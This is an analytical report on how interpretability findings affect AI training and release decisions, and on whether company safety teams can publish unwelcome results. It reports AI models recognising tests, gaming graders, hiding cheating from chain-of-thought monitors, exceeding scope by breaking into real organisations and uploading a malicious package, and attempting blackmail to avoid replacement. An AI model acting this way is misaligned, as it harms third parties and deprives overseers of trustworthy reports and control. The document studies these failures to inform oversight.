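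It makes sense for company teams to do most of the near-term work, because they can see unreleased models and private incident records. Cammarata's study shows that researchers can seek full explanations using open-weight models, so much of that work could move to universities and other outside groups. The shift at DeepMind and Anthropic would do more harm if nobody funded those groups to continue that work.

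### How much the agreement proves

Two leading teams reached similar conclusions within about a year, but not independently. DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's group, and Lindsey and several Anthropic colleagues commented on drafts of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey and Nanda also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others. Kantamneni, who wrote the critical study of SAEs with Nanda and others, later helped lead Anthropic's work on turning activations into English. Both teams also belong to companies that release models every few months, which would make near-term results attractive even if the ambitious aim were sound.

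Anthropic's change of mind still deserves weight, because the company had invested so much in the ambitious aim and its co-founder Olah had helped to start the field. The teams also emphasised different reasons, with DeepMind's researchers citing disappointment with a method and Anthropic's citing new problems that needed attention. Together, the two cases are fairly good evidence that near-term interpretability has become more valuable inside AI companies.

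They provide much weaker evidence that full explanation is impossible. Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead", but in its post, DeepMind's team says only that it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Cammarata claims that most neurons are already understandable, but the claim is too recent for other groups to have tested it thoroughly.

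## Do the findings change how models are trained and released?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned to near-term work to help with the models their companies are building now. In several public cases since 2025, a finding seems to have changed what a company did. Most of these cases come from Anthropic, and in nearly all of them the company is the only source.

### The inspection of Claude Sonnet 4.5

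Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but the score rose when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers also found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were active when the model read emails meant to lure it into blackmail, and suppressing them made the model much less likely to remark that it was in a test.

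Nanda credits one simple subtraction, but Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers also steered with sparse autoencoder features. Those features had become more active during post-training, so this more elaborate method contributed more than Nanda's summary suggests.

The effect was modest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the features explain only a small part of why the model misbehaved in some trials and not others. In every suppression experiment, the model still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. It also may not have been scheming, since recognising a test might have reminded it of its ethical principles. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubted that test awareness was the main reason for the better scores, because they had improved even in situations the model could easily have met in ordinary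 use, where it couldn't have known it was being tested.

Anthropic released the model with these findings in its system card, and recommended that inspecting a model's internals become a standard part of pre-release testing. The most visible change was to the tests. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results from three families of scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It no longer trusted them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

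That change would probably have happened without the inspection of Sonnet 4.5, because Haiku 4.5 often said it was in a test, and anyone reading its answers could see the problem. The inspection mainly gave Anthropic a reason to distrust answers that didn't mention tests.

A later Claude system card from Anthropic has a section on training procedures and monitoring for this awareness, and another on suppressing it again. The inspection has changed how the company interprets its tests, but the problem has grown. Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and its activations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

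### Interrupted training

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. It had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed its environments (the tasks and grading used in reinforcement learning) to stop the model from learning the behaviour again.

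This is probably the clearest public case of a company retraining a model because of how it behaved. But three days is a small loss, and a training team would have its own reasons to make the same decision, since a model that tailors its work to its grader is worse at its job. Anthropic does not say which team noticed the problem.

A longer interruption came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and it used the time to rebuild the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Its alignment training team now works with the reinforcement learning teams to improve environments, which supports the argument for merging the work, at least for this kind of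 fault.

Anthropic also admits that it failed to act on some findings. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty environments, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. It suspects that its failure to remove every faulty environment contributed to the security incidents described below.

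The evidence for this suspicion comes from a model that Anthropic trained on 80 environments that allowed cheating. The model later carried out cyberattacks in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. But all 80 environments had known flaws, a far higher proportion than in normal training, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the smaller number of flawed environments in normal training did.

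### A penalty on written reasoning

One reason for the April freeze was that some of Anthropic's runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. The company works hard to avoid this, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing. Google made a similar mistake and measured the effect.

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's researchers later compared the model's behaviour at the beginning and end of the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes their figures from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

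| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and 11 of them went unmentioned. If the signs of cheating are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 in the same number of tasks at the end, and about 46 went unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The number mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half when it had increased.

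In a similar run, Google's engineers had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, though the evidence is one small run that only Google can examine.

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run as an example of why. A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning that it cheated. In this run, the model learned to mention cheating less often, but it did not cheat any less. If the reasoning never affects the score, training is less likely to teach the model to hide cheating there, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can still catch it.

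The policy existed before the finding, since the penalty had reached the reasoning by accident. But the finding gives safety staff a concrete figure to cite against a colleague who wants to penalise bad reasoning, and a reason to check other runs for the same mistake. After its own accident, Anthropic added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to stop training from making that reasoning look innocent. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a model with 4 billion weights on text puzzles and penalizing only its final output, for example for using a particular word. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely, and training then rewards both.

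### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for similar cases, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* recounts. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. On August 4, AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing, one of the few cases here that a company was not the first to make public.

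In Anthropic's three incidents, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which they had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it to them. While collecting transcripts for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

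At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company believed them. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have used what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

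To test whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, the researchers restarted it from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, even though the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Mythos 5 seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

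Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but carried on in most of the reruns.

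Clearer instructions about which systems are off limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7. They might have helped much less with Mythos 5, which explained away the evidence, so it needed different training or an environment it could not leave.

In this diagnosis, interpretability gave only weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote differed from its internal state. The reruns gave much stronger evidence and needed no access to activations. In December 2025, Nanda had described this kind of investigation as a promising use for his field. He expected that if a model did something alarming, people would not respond properly until someone made a rigorous case for what had happened and why. He also thought interpretability researchers were good at such investigations even when they didn't look inside the model.

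### What Anthropic changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this work had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

The company added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also built a version for training, modified so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it. Outside testers now have to check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because models often look outside the environment when it can't. They also have to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may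 be false.

Most of these changes would have come without a science team. No one needs a theory of model behaviour to know that an environment described as sealed should be sealed, and Anthropic announced the pauses before it had finished its assessment. The investigation had more influence on the tests that followed. Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a wrongly configured exercise with no permitted solution. In one such simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the newer models' behaviour concerning too, though it is unsure how well simulated results predict real ones.

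The researchers did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. It had become less common over successive production models, and adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it further on a test they had kept separate. This is some evidence that the findings can improve training, but it comes from the company that builds the environments, and METR's investigation could still change that conclusion.

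The incidents also reflect poorly on the science teams' earlier work. Anthropic's auditors had access that outsiders lack, but their audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### Monitors in everyday use

Some findings change how a company monitors its models rather than how it trains them. Anthropic, for example, checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents.

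| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions during tests | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Cybersecurity classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

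The first result is less impressive than it looks because Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents and partly because of them. The last result is the most informative because it shows that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

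This is a strong argument for the activation-based monitors that Lindsey's team is developing, some of which Anthropic already uses. In principle, they could detect when a model doubts its own story. The weak interpretability evidence from the Mythos 5 transcript suggests that they can't yet do this reliably, which is consistent with Lindsey's warning against making them the main defence. Recognising a known topic, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, is easier, so good results on that task are little evidence that a monitor can detect self-deception.

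### Decisions about releases

Releases that a science team stopped or delayed are harder to find. The nearest case is probably Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The company still limits access in a similar way. Its generally available models, such as Claude Fable 5, have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, while some partners can use Mythos 5 without them. Legal and commercial caution might have led to the same policy, but someone had to measure the model's abilities before the company could decide who should have it.

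The same model also disrupted work inside Anthropic, in one of the most expensive responses described here. In early April the company's security team judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that risks were growing faster than defences. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

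Findings about alignment seem to have less influence until something goes wrong. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic released these models, at least to some customers, with the findings on record. It suspended the riskier tests and training only after models had attacked real organisations. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted the parallel.

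Anthropic had spent the spring repairing its training environments, which suggests it did not ignore the earlier findings. But such repairs also make better products. A delayed release would be stronger evidence that the findings had influence, because the company would give something up and other people would get most of the benefit. Anthropic has also disabled a new model, but it did so after a security directive from the White House, according to a PBS headline.

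Some findings have had no visible effect on a company's models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter much less, which surprised the team. If this is right, Google could use it to decide which stages of training to change, but the team says only that the result will inform its own future safety work.

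Other findings come too late to influence a release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its chain of thought shows, and in October 2026 it still scored higher on this than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its chain of thought may have trusted it too much.

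## Can a company team report unwelcome findings?

Most of what outsiders know about findings that changed a model or a release comes from the company that made the change. A science team may also learn things its employer would rather not publish, such as a fault in a product already on sale. A finding like that can fail to reach the public in four ways:

- Nobody starts the study, or managers stop it early.
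- The researchers finish the study, but the company does not publish it.
- The company publishes the result in milder terms than the evidence supports.
- The researcher leaves, and nobody continues the work.

Companies leave almost no record of studies they never start. There is better evidence of a company stopping a study, though it comes from Meta's social media business, not AI. In 2020, Meta ran Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then called off further work, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Outsiders learned of the dispute five years later, and only because American school districts had sued the company.

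### Google's reviews of research papers

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to, and wrote that if Google would not discuss this, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

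Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The paper still came out in March 2021, but by then Google had fired the team's other leader.

That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to present Google's technology negatively, and one manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". According to Google's internal guidance, projects that seemed harmless increasingly raised ethical, reputational or legal problems. These requests are a clearer case of softening than the argument over Gebru's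 paper, because the managers objected to the tone.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. One researcher said it had also held back a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing might look hostile. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

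Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable reason to withhold a paper than avoiding embarrassment, but either way readers don't see it. Even a six-month delay matters, because users may have switched to another model before they read about the faults of the first. DeepMind's interpretability team did publish its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders that spring, but those results reflected badly on a research method and did no obvious harm to Gemini.

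### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said limits on publishing were one reason he left in October 2024. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but said the limits had become too much for him.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it puts the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work, including on where disruption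 might arise.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company but a difficult rule for a research team, because researchers who study job losses may have no solution to offer. If they expect resistance to such studies, they will probably propose fewer of them, even if nobody blocks a paper.

People who left OpenAI once had a financial reason to keep quiet too. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise.

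### The dismissals of October 2026

In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, with co-authors from several companies. On October 8 the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI answered the next morning that it had dismissed them "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

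OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

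Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI has not explained which information the researchers mishandled. The company may have had a good case, since well-meaning people can break confidentiality rules. The dismissals also did not suppress METR's findings on Hugging Face, which METR had published in late August.

The dismissals probably did more damage to future investigations. Anyone at OpenAI who has to answer an outside evaluator's questions now knows that a colleague lost his job after answering such questions, but doesn't know what he did wrong. The three researchers feared this effect, and wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what its staff may tell evaluators.

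### Unflattering results that companies published

AI companies also publish a lot that reflects badly on their products. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials, even when told that the replacement shared its values.

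Results from invented scenarios do a company fairly little harm, because customers never see the behaviour. OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o that spring, by contrast, concerned a product in daily use. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, then explained how the fault had got through. Its release checks did not test for flattery. Some expert testers had reported, without difficulty, that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which users liked the update, and released it.

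Anthropic's disclosures about this year's break-ins are mixed evidence on whether a company team can report unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setup could not explain its behaviour. But AISI had already made the incident public in August, and Anthropic would have looked bad if it had said nothing.

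The break-in from January is better evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about it. But the company found it while preparing transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and METR might have noticed it later. The prospect of an outside reader may have led Anthropic to look again and made the result hard to leave out.

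The company was less frank with Congress. In a letter that it later retracted in part, it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin lists the letter among his complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and it is one of the episodes that Amodei agreed could have gone better. In August, Anthropic had blamed poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So a company's researchers and its lobbyists can describe the same event quite differently, and legislators may hear mainly from the lobbyists.

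### Tests by a competitor

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried another way to get unwelcome findings reported. Each company ran its own tests for misaligned behaviour on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on August 27.

Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own models, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

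A competitor has no reason to hide a rival's fault, but it may have reason to exaggerate it. Here both companies reported some results that favoured the other, which makes exaggeration less of a concern. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so no release depended on it. It also needed goodwill between companies that compete for the same customers. A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing.

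### METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic

An outside reviewer can catch a company softening unwelcome findings if the reviewer sees the same evidence the company saw and is allowed to report the softening. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much this depends on the terms of the review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims. Two of these are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

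In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but did neither. After feedback from the company, METR clarified some wording and improved its method in one respect, but changed none of its conclusions.

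That is reassuring about this review, but it doesn't show that the veto was harmless. Reviewers who know that a company can block their work may be more cautious from the first draft, and METR wanted to be invited back. This review also wasn't a hard test of the veto, because Anthropic had little reason to suppress METR's verdict. By Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

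METR has had several other arrangements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. METR's questions exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about whether its training might discourage a model from revealing harmful intentions in its written reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report, and METR gave its opinion of the five passages Anthropic planned to remove.

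In May 2026 METR criticised the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published both its original review and a version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original. Publishing both made it easier for readers to see what the company had first written.

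The largest review came in November. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and took no payment except free use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Review by METR | What METR could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Drafts with and without redactions, internal materials, staff | METR agreed that the risk was very low |
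| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other materials | METR assessed five redactions |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and some non-public materials | METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

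The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is, because the review with the most access lost most of its best evidence to redactions, while the one with the least access needed none. In November, METR said which conclusions depended on redacted evidence and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

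The November work also revealed a possible case of softening. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

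Anthropic could fairly reply that its best estimate was below two and that it thought even this was more likely too high than too low. But the public wording left out uncertainty that mattered, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

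Other companies have kept similar powers. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

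California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law protecting employees of frontier AI companies who report a danger. It forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

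Few of the disputes described above would clearly qualify for the law's protection. A paper on biased language models or a study of job losses falls far below the threshold. Korbak's case is closer because it concerned an attack by AI agents, but the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients. A researcher who gives METR too much information may have less protection than one who goes directly to the attorney general, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem.

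Securities law also protects staff at companies listed in the United States, such as Google and Meta, if they report that their employer misled investors. This could cover a false statement about a model's safety if the statement mattered to shareholders. It wouldn't help if the company simply never published a study.

Legal protection also works slowly. A dismissed researcher who wins a case years later may receive compensation, but by then other people will have stopped or finished the research. The protection probably helps most by making managers who know the law hesitate before they retaliate.

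### Publication rules and reporting lines

Rules that require publication can do more to prevent missing or softened results. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they redacted and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not specify which studies a company must run, and a carefully worded understatement would be hard to prosecute.

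Cotra would go further and make the evidence public, because nobody can develop good safety standards from judgements they can't examine. Publishing it would help other researchers find mistakes, but it conflicts with the company's wish to keep its training methods secret from competitors.

A company can also decide who hears bad news first. Findings can easily get lost if they have to go through one manager who is also responsible for a launch. When Google moved its responsibility team to the division that handles lobbying, it put the team under a manager less involved in launches but more concerned with the company's public image. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security can delay a release, but this power is useful only if researchers can contact the committee without permission from the executives whose decision they question. Listed companies already handle accounting complaints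 this way, through a committee of independent directors.

### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31.

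Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have such teams, so the commitment should matter more at Nvidia, SpaceX and Meta, which dismissed its newly hired safety specialists this autumn. A permanent team makes it more likely that someone will start a study that might produce unwelcome findings. An auditor could ask what the team found and whether managers acted on it.

The commitments are voluntary, however, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor on a narrow contract and a small team that reports to the head of product. The standards will be much more useful if they specify whom the team reports to, what the auditor may see, and who can edit its report.

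### Counting suppressed findings

Nobody can say how often AI companies suppress findings, because there is no public record when researchers quietly drop a project and stay in their jobs. The cases that become public usually involve a resignation, a leak or a lawsuit.

The number of faults a company publishes is also a misleading guide. Suppose two companies each find 20 serious faults in their models in a year, and one publishes 15 while the other publishes two. The company that published 15 will look much worse, even though it was more honest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept private, but only on the assumption that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

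Missing and softened results are easier to measure in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues could count both by comparing published antidepressant trials with the American drug regulator's own records of all 74 trials. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 had appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 had never been published, 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive, and only three had been published as negative or doubtful.

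AI has no such register, and some arrangements make the gap worse. In METR's study of several companies in early 2026, any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR disclosed this condition, so readers know that a company with bad results could have dropped out unannounced.

A company could list each safety study with an evaluator when the study begins, including any that would embarrass the company if it succeeded. The evaluator could later publish how many studies the company had finished, how many it had released and how many it had stopped, without revealing trade secrets. The list would still omit studies that nobody dared to propose. To find those, the evaluator would have to interview current and former researchers, and the company would have to let them answer freely.

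## What the companies spend on this work and what they gain from it

Outsiders cannot count the studies that companies drop, and they have trouble counting the people who do the work. Frontier companies rarely publish figures on their safety staff or computing power, so most estimates rely on job titles, published papers and a few disclosures. These estimates also don't match the science teams exactly, because they usually cover "safety" staff, which can include people who build filters or write policy and can leave out researchers who study models for other reasons.

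### Counting people

Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of these staff, and xAI had two or three. Mentat points out that Olson does not define a safety job or disclose how she counted.

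*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) found far fewer. McAleese estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He based each organisation's figure on what he calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had kept rising, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher.

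McAleese's count of 15 people at OpenAI is close to the 16 that Daniel Kokotajlo gave Fortune in August 2024. Both men used narrow definitions. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the safety of future AGI systems, and McAleese included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. The 200 in Mentat's summary probably includes many people who protect current products from misuse.

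The share of staff who do this work depends heavily on who is counted. McAleese lists 85 technical researchers across the three companies and no team at xAI. Including the governance staff he lists at OpenAI and DeepMind brings the total to 105. A critic might compare that total with all 11,000 employees, while a company might say the fair comparison is with its other researchers. If, for illustration, a quarter of the employees are researchers, there are 2,750 of them.

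| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical researchers | 85 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| The same, plus his governance staff | 105 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Olson's count | 373 | 3.4% | 13.6% |

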